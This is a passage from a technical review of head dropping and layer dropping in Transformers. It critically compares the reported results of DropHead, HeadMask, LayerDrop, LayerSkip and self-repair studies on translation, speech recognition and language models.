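Zhou and colleagues point out that regularization alone could produce a better score, so they tested head dominance separately. They removed one head at a time from the trained translation models and defined each layer's dominant head as the one whose removal lowered BLEU the most. They then averaged that drop over the layers for each of the three kinds of attention. In another experiment, they applied scheduled DropHead to one kind of attention at a time.

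| Kind of attention | Cost of losing the dominant head: baseline | With constant DropHead | With scheduled DropHead | BLEU when only this kind has scheduled DropHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 28.9 |
| Encoder–decoder attention | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 29.1 |
| Decoder self-attention | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 28.7 |

Scheduled DropHead cut the cost by a third in encoder–decoder attention and by 40% in encoder self-attention. The reductions were larger in the 32-head models. For example, the cost in encoder–decoder attention fell from 0.92 to 0.54. Most of the reduction came from dropping heads, and the schedule added a little more.

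These numbers show that removing the most important head lowers performance less with DropHead, but this would also happen if the other heads served mainly as backups. Zhou and colleagues report only the drop from removing that head. Comparing it with the drop from removing a typical head would be more informative, because if DropHead reduced both by a third, the heads would be as unequal as before.

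When heads were pruned in order of importance score, using the method of Michel and colleagues, models trained with DropHead also kept more of their BLEU score than models trained without it, and those trained with the scheduled version kept the most. This test again measures robustness.

The last column of the table is mixed evidence that DropHead works by reducing dominance. In support, DropHead helped most in encoder–decoder attention, where losing the dominant head hurt most, and did nothing for decoder self-attention, where losing it hurt least.

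If DropHead raised scores by putting idle heads to work, we would expect the opposite ordering, with self-attention gaining the most, because it had the most heads to spare. When Michel and colleagues pruned each kind of attention separately in their English–French model, translation collapsed once they removed more than 60% of the encoder–decoder heads. With only 20% of the heads left in either kind of self-attention, the model still scored around 30 BLEU. Zhou and colleagues call their result consistent with this earlier finding, and it is in the sense that encoder–decoder attention makes the most use of having many heads. But their result suggests that DropHead helps where many heads were already in use.

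### Does early dropping matter?

Zhou and colleagues compared the V-shaped schedule with a constant rate and with two simpler schedules, one rising from zero to the peak over all of training and the other falling from the peak to zero. They reported one BLEU score for each.

| Drop rate over training | Average rate | Final rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DropHead | 0 | 0 | 28.7 |
| Falling | 0.1 | 0 | 28.7 |
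| Rising | 0.1 | 0.2 | 29.0 |
| Constant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 29.2 |
| V-shaped | 0.1 | 0.2 | 29.4 |

The falling schedule comes closest to directly testing early prevention. It keeps the rate above 0.1 for the first half of training, so it drops far more heads early on than the V-shaped schedule does. If keeping heads equal at the start were enough, this schedule should have done well, but it scored no better than training without DropHead. All the schedules that ended at the peak rate beat that baseline.

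The early-prevention account could still hold if dominance returns once dropping fades out. Early dropping would then be necessary but would have to continue. To test this, one could measure how much performance drops when the dominant head is removed from the model trained with the falling schedule, but Zhou and colleagues measured this only for the constant and V-shaped versions. Overfitting could also explain the result. If the falling run used the reduced feed-forward dropout of 0.2, it finished training with less regularization than the baseline, just when overfitting is most likely.

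The comparison between the rising and V-shaped schedules favours early dropping. The two schedules are almost the same after warmup, so their difference of 0.4 BLEU would have to come from the warmup steps. With 4,000 warmup steps, this is the first 1.3% of training, when learning rates were still low. Such a brief intervention could have a lasting effect if small early differences between heads grow. But 0.4 BLEU is a lot to attribute to it when each schedule has only one score. Repeated runs with different random seeds would show whether the difference is larger than the variation between runs.

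The timing is also a problem. In the small model that Michel and colleagues followed, the ranking of heads emerged between the second and tenth epochs. With the original settings for the large Transformer, 4,000 steps process about 100 million source tokens, roughly one pass through the data that Zhou and colleagues used. The drop rate in the V-shaped schedule would therefore reach zero at about the end of the first epoch and still be only around 0.03 by the tenth. If the ranking emerges over similar epochs in the larger model, DropHead is nearly switched off while it forms. The ranking may emerge in an earlier epoch, since one epoch of the larger dataset contains many more training steps. Tracking head importance during a DropHead run would settle this, but nobody has done so.

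The comparison best supports dropping heads late in training. That fits the overfitting half of the rationale. It also fits the way Zhou and colleagues tested the models, which was to average the last ten saved versions of each one. Under the falling schedule, those versions came from a period with almost no dropping.

### Later tests

*Multi-branch Attentive Transformer* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to an independent test of head dropping, though on a different architecture. Fan, Xie and colleagues replaced each attention layer with two to four parallel copies, called branches, and averaged their outputs. Their main method drops whole branches, but they also tried dropping each head separately, at a constant rate and with the usual scaling factor of 1/(1 − p). They tested five model sizes on five small translation tasks between English and German, Spanish or French.

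At a drop rate of 0.2, head dropping beat no dropping in 24 of the 25 cases, by an average of 0.52 BLEU. This is close to the 0.5 that Zhou and colleagues found with a constant rate, and it comes from many more runs. When each method used its best rate, dropping whole branches did slightly better than dropping heads in 18 of the 25 cases.

This is weaker support for DropHead than it looks, because Fan, Xie and colleagues also dropped whole feed-forward parts at the same rate, which contributed to the gain. In one model with three branches, BLEU was 33.98 with no dropping, 34.98 when they dropped only branches, and 35.70 when they dropped both branches and feed-forward parts. They do not report the same comparison for heads.

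All the branches in these 25 cases also began as copies of one trained Transformer. Identical branches that receive identical gradients stay identical unless something random separates them, such as dropping different heads in different branches. Some of the gain may come from letting the copies diverge, which would not help an ordinary Transformer, whose heads start out different.

Researchers have since used related methods. Sun and colleagues mask a fixed number of heads in each batch, *Stochastic Attention Head Removal* (2020) drops heads at random in speech recognition models, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) does so during safety fine-tuning. None of these replicates the V-shaped schedule, and there seems to be no published replication.

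*Not All Attention Is All You Need* (Wu, Zhao and Zhang, 2021) gives some reason to doubt that one schedule suits all tasks, though it cites DropHead without comparing against it. Its method, AttendOut, drops individual attention scores, the numbers that go into the softmax. A small extra network learns which scores to drop for each input, and receives a reward when a model trained with its choices outperforms a copy trained without them.

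The drop rates that emerged during fine-tuning varied by layer and dataset. On QNLI, a question-answering task, the rate in the first layer stayed near 0.55 while the rate in the fourth fell steadily. On CoLA, which tests whether the model can judge if a sentence is grammatical and has only 8,500 training sentences, some rates ended near 0.9. Wu and colleagues then replaced the learned choices with random ones that roughly followed the same curves. For RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, this raised the CoLA score from 62.5 to 63.3 and QNLI accuracy from 92.0 to 92.6, but accuracy on a third task, SWAG, fell from 83.8 to 83.6. A schedule can therefore help even when the dropping is random, but these schedules were fitted to each dataset, whereas DropHead uses one shape for all layers and tasks.

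No one appears to have run the experiment that Zhou and colleagues proposed either, which was to pretrain BERT with DropHead from the start. Wu and colleagues give a reason to expect less from dropout during pretraining, which usually makes few passes over a very large dataset and so carries less risk of overfitting. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), models pretrained with no dropout did better than models with ordinary dropout, whether it lasted throughout or only for the first 35% of training. Those runs dropped single numbers, which rarely removes a whole head, so they are weak evidence about whether DropHead would keep heads from becoming dominant during pretraining.

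## What head dropping does to the heads

Zhou and colleagues found that removing the dominant head reduces performance less after training with DropHead, which could happen for different reasons. The heads may have become equal, so that each contributes about as much as the others, or alike, so that several perform the same function. Or they may only have become replaceable, so that removing any one of them does little harm even though a few still contribute the most. Later experiments on translation measured how equal the heads became, and experiments on speech recognition measured how alike they became.

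### Equal heads and better translations

HeadMask, a training method from Sun and colleagues, masks 18 of the base Transformer's 144 heads in every batch. Unlike DropHead, it always removes the same number of heads, and it chooses them from the whole model rather than layer by layer.

They compared two ways of choosing the 18 heads. Random masking picks 18 at random. Targeted masking picks the 18 with the highest importance scores on the current batch, so that the weaker heads have to produce the translation. Computing those scores takes a forward and a backward pass without a weight update, before the usual training step with the chosen heads masked. These extra passes roughly double the computation per step.

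| Direction | BLEU, no masking | Random masking | Targeted masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese → English (mean of three tests) | 44.39 | 45.08 | 44.76 |
| Romanian → English | 32.17 | 32.85 | 32.95 |
| Vietnamese → English | 26.49 | 26.85 | 26.36 |
| Turkish → English | 17.29 | 17.56 | 17.48 |
| English → Romanian | 31.98 | 32.64 | 32.47 |
| English → Vietnamese | 28.07 | 28.46 | 28.06 |
| English → Turkish | 15.74 | 16.16 | 16.10 |

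Random masking helped in all seven translation directions, by an average of 0.50 BLEU. Targeted masking gained 0.29 BLEU on average and did slightly worse than no masking in both Vietnamese directions. It beat random masking only from Romanian to English. Each score comes from a single model, and some of the gaps between the two methods are tiny, so the overall pattern is more informative than any one row.

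Sun and colleagues also computed the variance and mean of the heads' importance scores for the four directions into English. A lower variance means the scores are closer together.

| Into English from | Variance: no masking, random, targeted | Mean: no masking, random, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 77.3, 33.2, 9.1 | 27.15, 19.62, 18.95 |
| Romanian | 552.9, 256.0, 72.7 | 47.18, 39.96, 37.30 |
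| Vietnamese | 100.7, 48.3, 14.1 | 17.96, 14.86, 18.96 |
| Turkish | 1,767.7, 900.7, 188.9 | 83.79, 74.05, 85.12 |

Targeted masking made the heads by far the most equal, yet random masking usually translated better. More equality therefore did not mean better translation.

The variances also overstate how much random masking equalized the heads, because variance falls when every score shrinks by the same factor, even though the heads are as unequal as before. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean corrects for this. In the Chinese–English model, this ratio was 32% without masking, 29% with random masking and 16% with targeted masking. Random masking cut the variance by more than half but barely changed the relative inequality. In the other three models, random masking reduced the ratio by between a sixth and a fifth, while targeted masking reduced it by more than half.

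Sun and colleagues write that both methods lower the mean importance, which they take as a sign that the model depends less on each individual head. In their results, the mean fell under random masking, but under targeted masking it rose for Vietnamese and Turkish. Since the scores also moved closer together, many of the weaker heads in those two models must have scored higher, as one would hope if idle heads had started to contribute. But the Vietnamese model translated slightly worse than the baseline, and the Turkish model gained only 0.19 BLEU.

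Equality among heads could still be useful if targeted masking also does harm that cancels the benefit. Sun and colleagues suspect the masking is too harsh. One possible reason is that it scores heads separately on each batch, so a head that specializes in some kind of sentence is most likely to be masked when those sentences come up, and then it gets no gradient from them. Masking the most important heads only some of the time would show whether a milder version keeps the equality and translates better.

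### Similar attention patterns in speech recognition

In a speech recognizer, attention moves information between frames, which are short slices of audio. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that in many trained heads each frame attended almost entirely to itself, so the head passed on its input with only a linear change. *Stochastic Attention Head Removal* first tested whether such heads were needed, by deleting 12 of them from a 48-head encoder and retraining the model from scratch on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. The smaller model got 3.5% of characters wrong on the main test, the same as the full model.

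Finding the best set of heads to delete this way would take many training runs, so they removed heads at random instead. For each utterance, they dropped each head with a fixed probability and rescaled the remaining heads by the usual constant factor. The table shows the percentage of words that a Transformer got wrong after training on Switchboard, 260 hours of telephone conversations. The first number in each pair is for the Switchboard test and the second is for Callhome, a harder test.

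| Random seed | No removal | Removal probability of 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0, 18.1 | 8.6, 17.2 |
| 2 | 9.1, 18.2 | 8.7, 16.9 |
| 3 | 9.1, 17.9 | 8.7, 16.8 |

The average error fell by 0.4 points on Switchboard and 1.1 on Callhome. Zhang and colleagues also ran two seeds each at removal probabilities of about 8% and 17%, and all four runs beat all three baselines on both tests. These repeated runs are firmer evidence of a real gain than the single scores for DropHead and HeadMask. The gain also carried over to the Conformer, a speech model that adds convolution layers to the Transformer. A removal probability of 20% lowered its error from 8.4% to 8.1% on Switchboard and from 17.1% to 16.4% on Callhome.

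To see what had changed inside the model, they compared Conformers trained with and without 10% head removal. The training loss was higher with removal in every epoch, which they expected because each update trains only part of the network. A higher training loss with a lower test error is also typical of methods that simply reduce overfitting.

They then measured how similar the heads' attention patterns were. For every pair of heads in a layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the two heads' attention weights from each frame and averaged it over frames. The result is 1 if the two heads always distribute their attention identically and 0 if they never attend to the same frames. In the encoder, head removal made the patterns more similar.

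Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that every head had learned the most essential patterns and could still add information of its own. In their view, the baseline's heads differ because a few learn these patterns and the rest pick up inessential features. The same measurement could also mean, less favourably, that the heads became backup copies of one another, which the squared-error penalty would encourage.

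In both accounts, the heads came to share a pattern, but the accounts differ on what else each head does. Attention weights can't show which is right, because two heads can attend to the same frame and extract different information from it through their value matrices. Removing heads in pairs would be more informative, because if two heads are copies, removing both should do much more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

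Results from other speech models are also evidence against treating similarity as the source of the gain. *Analysis of Self-Attention Head Diversity for Conformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (Audhkhasi, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studied a Conformer with 17 encoder layers of eight heads, trained on 960 hours of audiobooks without head dropping. Its heads grew highly correlated during training, and in the last layer nearly all pairs attended to the same frames. The researchers then added a penalty for similarity between heads to the training loss. Applying it to the attention weights reduced their similarity score from about 6 to 0.4, and the error on the harder development set fell from 5.1% to 4.8%. The corresponding test result is more reliable, because they had tuned the strength of the penalty on the development data, and the test error fell only from 5.2% to 5.1%. Penalizing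 similar queries instead reduced the test error to 5.0%.

Error rates therefore fell in one set of experiments where heads became more alike and in another where they became less alike. The models and data differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But evidently neither change is necessary for better speech recognition.

Audhkhasi and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs, which were almost uncorrelated in the baseline even though the attention patterns matched. This doesn't show that the heads were doing different jobs, because the outputs were compared before the final matrix combines them, when each head still has its own arbitrary coordinates. If a head's output were rotated and the final matrix undid the rotation, the model would behave the same, so two heads that do the same job can have outputs that look unrelated. Comparing the outputs after the final matrix,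 where all heads add to the same vector, would avoid this problem.

### Self-repair in models trained without dropout

Language models compensate for missing parts even when nobody has trained them to. When researchers ablate one component, later components change their output in a way that partly makes up for it, an effect called self-repair. So if some heads act as backups, head dropping may not be the reason, even though it trains the model with heads missing.

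The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three "name mover" heads, which supply the name, and eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured the margin between the right name's logit and the wrong name's, logits being the scores that the model turns into probabilities. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

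To check that the backups produced the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups' outputs at the values they had in the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

The researchers who first described the backup heads suspected that dropout had produced them. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, relays a similar suggestion, that dropout on attention weights is one reason BERT has redundant heads. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested a language model with seven billion parameters that had been trained without any dropout, including layer dropping. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. Later attention layers often then contributed more to the answer, and late feed-forward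 layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's favoured answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though dropout could still strengthen it. Comparing self-repair in otherwise identical models trained with and without head dropping would measure any such effect.

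Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single heads too, on ordinary training text and in several model families. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the correct token's logit by itself, with the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The repair was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit even rose after the removal. They suggest that self-repair may explain why Michel and colleagues could remove single heads with so little harm.

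### Backups or counterweights

Part of self-repair can come from normalization, the step that rescales the model's final vector to a standard size, rather than from another head having learned the missing head's job. If removing a head makes that vector shorter, normalization enlarges everything that remains, including other parts' contributions to the correct answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they call the figure a rough guide.

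They also found neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head adds. Suppose a head adds x to the correct logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, for a net effect of 0.3x. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The model appears to have repaired the other 0.7x, even though it has no backup for the head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the answer. Instead of deleting those neurons, they turned their signal down gradually and measured how much each later component r contributed to the correct answer. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

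E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false, and −1 when the signal matches the one for the opposite answer. The term own_r is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal. If γ_r is negative, the component is a counterweight that opposes the signal in the intact model, and does so less as the signal weakens. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat at first and then rise.

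Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the components checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the tasks and measures differ.

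There is strong evidence that much of the apparent repair is already under way in the intact model, but it is less clear that this explains all of it. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task, read the answer at a single token, and selected components whose weights pointed to words such as "true" or "false". In GPT-2 small, the backups' support for the right name rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the removal, so as a group they were already helping the right answer rather than opposing it.

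### What a small loss after ablation can hide

Removing one head can cause the same small loss in models that divide the work among their parts very differently. Consider three invented models whose full output is 1. In the first, five heads contribute 0.2 each. In the second, one head contributes everything, and a backup supplies 0.8 if that head is missing. In the third, one head contributes 1, a later component cancels 0.8 of it, and other parts contribute the remaining 0.8. The "partner" in the table is another of the five heads in the first model, the backup in the second, and the cancelling component in the third.

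| Model | Change without the main head | Change without its partner | Change without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal heads | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| One dominant head with a backup | −0.2 | 0 | −1.0 |
| One strong head with a counterweight | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

Removing the main head worsens the result by 0.2 in every case, even though only the first model shares its work evenly, so the differences between the models show up only in the other removals. In the second model the backup appears useless when removed alone, as happens with real backups. When Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they ranked heads by how much that effect grew after they removed the name movers, the figure was 94%.

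The same ambiguity affects DropHead's dominant-head test, because head dropping trains a model on exactly the situation in which a backup is useful.

Importance scores also fail to reveal when heads compensate for one another, because they measure how the loss responds with every head in place. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer Transformers to sort lists of numbers and examined components that had large gradients but seemed to matter little. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, while removing a model's whole set together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as fourteen times the damage that single removals predict, but that ratio compares the effect of removing several components with the average effect of removing one, so the excess over the sum of their separate effects is smaller. Unlike the score in HeadMask, Ye's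 score uses the gradients of a component's weights and leaves out the size of its output. But both scores are first derivatives, so the low variances in HeadMask cannot show whether the heads do separate work or duplicate each other's.

Removing many heads together is a better test, and Sun and colleagues also did this, starting with the most important heads in their trained models and continuing in order of importance. Models trained with HeadMask lost BLEU more slowly than the baseline, and the advantage grew as the number of heads masked in training rose from 18 to 36 to 54. This shows that the models withstand the loss of many important heads, which a single backup head could not make possible. However, the test resembles their training, especially under targeted masking, where the most important heads were missing at every update.

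To show that the heads had become equal, Sun and colleagues would also have needed to remove heads from the same models starting with the least important, then compare the two curves. They plotted the least-important-first curve only for the baseline.

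## Dropping whole layers

Researchers have also dropped whole layers to make deep networks trainable, to save computation, and to produce models that users can cut to a smaller size. They did not aim to make layers contribute equally, and some of their methods encourage layers to contribute unequally.

### Stochastic depth

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, introduced the idea for residual networks, which are image classifiers built from blocks of convolution layers. Each block adds its output to its input, as a Transformer layer does. For every batch of training images, the method draws a mask value b for each block, and block ℓ computes

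H_ℓ = ReLU(b_ℓ · f_ℓ(H_{ℓ−1}) + H_{ℓ−1})

Here f_ℓ is the block's own calculation, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When b = 1 the block works as usual, and when b = 0 it passes on its input unchanged, because that input has no negative numbers. Skipping a block saves time because it needs no forward or backward pass. At test time the network uses every block and multiplies the output of each f_ℓ by the probability of keeping that block in training.

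The drop rate rises linearly with depth, from almost zero at the first block to 0.5 at the last. Huang and colleagues reasoned that early blocks should be dropped less often because they extract simple features that later blocks use. In their usual network of 54 blocks, about 40 are active on average in each training step, which saves roughly a quarter of the training time.

Stochastic depth lowered the error from 6.41% to 5.25% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and from 27.76% to 24.98% on the 100-class version. It did not help on the much larger ImageNet, where the error was 21.98% with it and 21.78% without. It also made it possible to train a network of 1,202 layers, which reached an error of 4.91% on CIFAR-10. "Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth" attributes the gains mainly to stronger gradients in the early layers, because gradients fade as they pass back through many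 layers and each training step uses a shorter network. It also attributes them to the averaging of many subnetworks.

A drop rate that rises with depth should make layers' contributions less equal, at least under the squared-error penalty for random removal. The penalty's factor, p/(1 − p), is 1 at a drop rate of 0.5 and about 0.11 at a rate of 0.1. If two components with these rates must produce a fixed total output, the penalty is smallest when the one with the lower rate contributes nine times as much as the other. The outputs of blocks in sequence do not simply add up, but the penalty probably still favours larger contributions from the layers that training drops least often.

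### LayerDrop

Fan and colleagues designed LayerDrop, their method for Transformers, for regularization and for pruning without retraining.

They describe the method as a mask on the weights. An older method, DropConnect, multiplies a weight matrix W entry by entry with a random matrix M of zeros and ones, so it removes single weights. LayerDrop adds the condition that M must have the same value for all weights in a group:

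M[i] = M[j] whenever i and j belong to the same group G

If each group is a layer, a single draw keeps or removes the whole layer. The same formula applies to heads or feed-forward matrices if those are the groups.

Every layer has the same drop rate. With N layers, an average of N(1 − p) are active in a step. To prepare a model for pruning to r layers, Fan and colleagues set this average equal to r, which gives

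p* = 1 − r/N

For a 16-layer model, the rule gives a drop rate of 0.25 for keeping 12 layers, 0.5 for keeping eight, and 0.75 for keeping four. Almost all the experiments used p = 0.2, which leaves 12.8 of 16 layers on average. The paper recommends 0.5 for users who want very small models.

At p = 0.2, a random draw leaves eight or fewer of the 16 layers less than 1% of the time, and any particular set of eight comes up about once in 2.3 million draws. A user who halves the model is therefore running a network that probably never appeared in training. Yet a 16-layer language model still worked when cut to eight layers, with a validation perplexity of 20.78 that fine-tuning improved only to 20.56. Its tolerance for missing layers must have carried over from training other, mostly longer, subnetworks.

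Fan and colleagues mostly removed every other layer. To prune a share p of the layers, their rule removes layer d whenever d is a multiple of 1/p rounded down. Counting from one, halving a 16-layer model removes layers 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16, while pruning a quarter removes layers 4, 8, 12 and 16. For deeper cuts, such as p = 0.75, 1/p rounds down to 1 and the rule would remove every layer. Applying the halving step twice instead leaves four layers.

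Searching for the best set of layers on validation data, or learning a separate drop rate for each layer, worked only slightly better than this simple rule.

### Scores at full depth

The table compares published baselines with LayerDrop models that keep all their layers at test time. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Task and measure | Baseline | LayerDrop, same depth | LayerDrop, deeper model |
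|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 language modelling, perplexity | 18.7 (16 layers) | 18.3 | 17.7 (40 layers) |
| WMT14 English–German translation, BLEU | 29.3 (6 encoder layers) | 29.6 | 30.2 (12 encoder layers) |
| CNN–Dailymail summarization, ROUGE-1 | 40.1 (6 decoder layers) | 40.5 | 41.1 (8 decoder layers) |
| IWSLT German–English translation, BLEU | 34.4 | 34.5 | not reported |

At the same depth, the gains are small, and on IWSLT, which has only 160,000 sentence pairs, there was almost no gain. Fan and colleagues attribute the IWSLT result to a small network that already had plenty of other regularization. They also tuned the ordinary dropout rate for their own runs on WMT14 and WikiText-103, so some of the gain there may come from tuning.

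The deeper models did even better, but they also had more parameters (423 million for the 40-layer language model, against 247 million for the 16-layer one). For translation, LayerDrop helped with training itself, because the same model with 12 encoder layers diverged without it. Fan and colleagues note that better initialization could also have kept it stable.

Layer dropping hardly changed the scores of a 24-layer RoBERTa on four language understanding tasks. The differences ranged from −0.1 to +0.4 points across two sets of pretraining data.

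LayerDrop also made training faster. On a 16-layer model, dropping half the layers almost doubled the number of words processed per second. Dropping layers at the usual rate of 0.2 saves about a fifth of the computation in the layers.

### Scores after pruning

Fan and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer RoBERTa with LayerDrop, cut it to six or three layers, and fine-tuned it on each task. They compared the pruned models with RoBERTa models pretrained on the same data with six or three layers from the start. The table shows their accuracy.

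| Task | 6 layers: from scratch, pruned | 3 layers: from scratch, pruned |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 82.3, 82.9 | 78.1, 78.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 82.5, 85.3 | 79.4, 75.1 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 89.7, 89.4 | 86.2, 86.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.1, 92.5 | 90.3, 90.5 |

The pruned models scored higher in five of the eight comparisons, mostly by half a point or less. The two large differences are both on MRPC and have opposite signs. MRPC's development set has only about 400 sentence pairs, so the pruned three-layer model's 4.3-point deficit amounts to around 18 pairs, and neither MRPC result is strong evidence by itself.

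Pruning a model trained with LayerDrop gives small models about as good as ones trained from scratch, so a single pretraining run produces both the large and small models. On translation, summarization and language modelling, the pruned models did better than small ones trained from scratch. Pruning a model trained without LayerDrop gave poor results on those tasks, as one would expect if the network learns to cope without layers by having them dropped during training.

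### Dropping heads compared with dropping layers

Fan and colleagues compared several kinds of structured dropout on WikiText-103. Dropping only heads gave worse results than dropping whole layers, and it saves no time because the hardware computes heads in parallel. Dropping attention and feed-forward sub-layers separately worked about as well as dropping whole layers. Combining head dropping with layer dropping improved results further.

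One possible reason is that dropping heads is a weaker intervention at the same rate. Suppose an attention part has eight heads that contribute equally to a total of 1. At p = 0.2, the squared-error penalty is 0.25 for dropping the whole part but only 0.03 for dropping the heads separately. Dropping heads also leaves the feed-forward parts intact. A fair comparison would use each method's own best rate. Fan, Xie and colleagues did this in the multi-branch experiments, and dropping whole branches still did slightly better than dropping heads.

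The comparison is of prediction quality, so it does not show that layer dropping reduces dominance among layers more than head dropping, such as DropHead, reduces it among heads.

### The first and last layers stay the most important

Fan and colleagues also tested which layers a model trained with LayerDrop depends on most. They repeatedly pruned a 16-layer language model to eight randomly chosen layers, then averaged, for each layer, the perplexity of 20 pruned models that lacked it. Models without the first or last layer did worst. Removing the entire first or second half of the layers was especially harmful.

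Their explanation is that the first layers process the raw input and the last ones prepare the final vector for predicting a word. Dropping layers at a uniform rate did not spread these specialized jobs over the other layers. Position may also matter, because later layers can adjust when a middle layer is missing, but only the final prediction step follows the last layer.

Fan and colleagues did not report the same measurement for a model trained without LayerDrop, so its layers may have been just as unequal, or even more so.

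### LayerSkip: relying less on late layers

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, used layer dropping to let a language model stop before its last layer. In an ordinary Llama model with 32 layers, they read off the token each layer would predict if it were the last. On one coding prompt, the prediction for a token took 23 layers on average to settle, and even easy tokens sometimes needed all 32. They wanted the model to rely more on its early layers and use the late ones only for hard tokens.

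With L layers numbered from 0 to L − 1, their drop rate for layer l is

p_l = p_max · (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1)

The first layer is never dropped, and the last is dropped at the maximum rate, p_max. With p_max = 0.1, a layer halfway up has a rate of about 0.04, and the model loses around 4% of its layers in an average step. When training started from random initialization, the rates also rose from zero during training.

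LayerSkip combines layer dropping with an early-exit loss. The step that produces a model's word predictions normally receives only the last layer's output. The early-exit loss trains that same step to predict the next token from earlier layers' outputs too. The table shows Llama models before and after further pretraining with both layer dropping and this loss. TriviaQA consists of open-ended factual questions.

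| Model and measure | All layers, before and after | First half of the layers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia | 4.32 → 4.30 | 1,900 → 8.12 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 46.0 → 43.1 | 38.9 → 40.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 58.5 → 56.8 | 0.6 → 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, perplexity on Wikipedia | 5.63 → 5.38 | 110,000 → 12.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.5 → 60.5 | 27.6 → 38.1 |
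| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 65.5 → 62.5 | 0.0 → 14.8 |

With only half of their layers, the models performed far better than before, but they still answered few open-ended questions correctly. The full models lost accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA, and Llama 3 lost more than Llama 2. These results do not separate the effect of dropping layers from that of the early-exit loss, which directly trains the middle layers for the task in the last column.

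The early layers can also speed up text generation. In self-speculative decoding, they draft several tokens quickly, and the remaining layers check the whole draft at once and correct it. This made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast, depending on the model and task.

LayerSkip therefore aims at unequal contributions. If it succeeds, the late layers matter less on most tokens than they did before.

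### Layer dropping in language model pretraining

Most developers of large language models stopped using dropout in pretraining, and *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* supports that choice for ordinary dropout. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) argue that dropping layers is different because it saves computation. They ran more than 2,400 training experiments on models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters, mostly with 20 training tokens per parameter.

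Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues first worked out details that earlier papers had often left unstated. The published code for LayerDrop and LayerSkip does not rescale the surviving layers, but they found that dividing by 1 − p kept activations at a stable size, so the best learning rate stayed about the same for small and moderate drop rates. Drawing a separate mask for each sequence worked better than using one mask for the whole batch. Dropping whole layers gave slightly lower losses than dropping attention and feed-forward parts separately, although Fan and colleagues had expected dropping them separately to work better in very deep networks.

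They then compared ways of spreading the dropping over layers and over time, with each saving the same amount of computation. The table shows validation loss when dropping saved 10% of the computation.

| Drop rate across layers | Drop rate over training | 271M | 503M | 906M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | none | 2.294 | 2.110 | 1.953 |
| Same for all layers | constant | 2.331 | 2.141 | 1.977 |
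| Every other layer only | constant | 2.323 | 2.143 | 1.979 |
| Rising with depth | constant | 2.328 | 2.132 | 1.972 |
| Rising with depth | rising | 2.357 | 2.172 | 2.014 |
| Rising with depth | falling | 2.312 | 2.116 | 1.955 |

The falling schedule was clearly the best form of dropping, and it raised the loss less in larger models. At 5% savings, the 906M model had a loss of 1.951, compared with 1.953 for the model without dropping. It would take repeated runs to show that such a small difference is an improvement.

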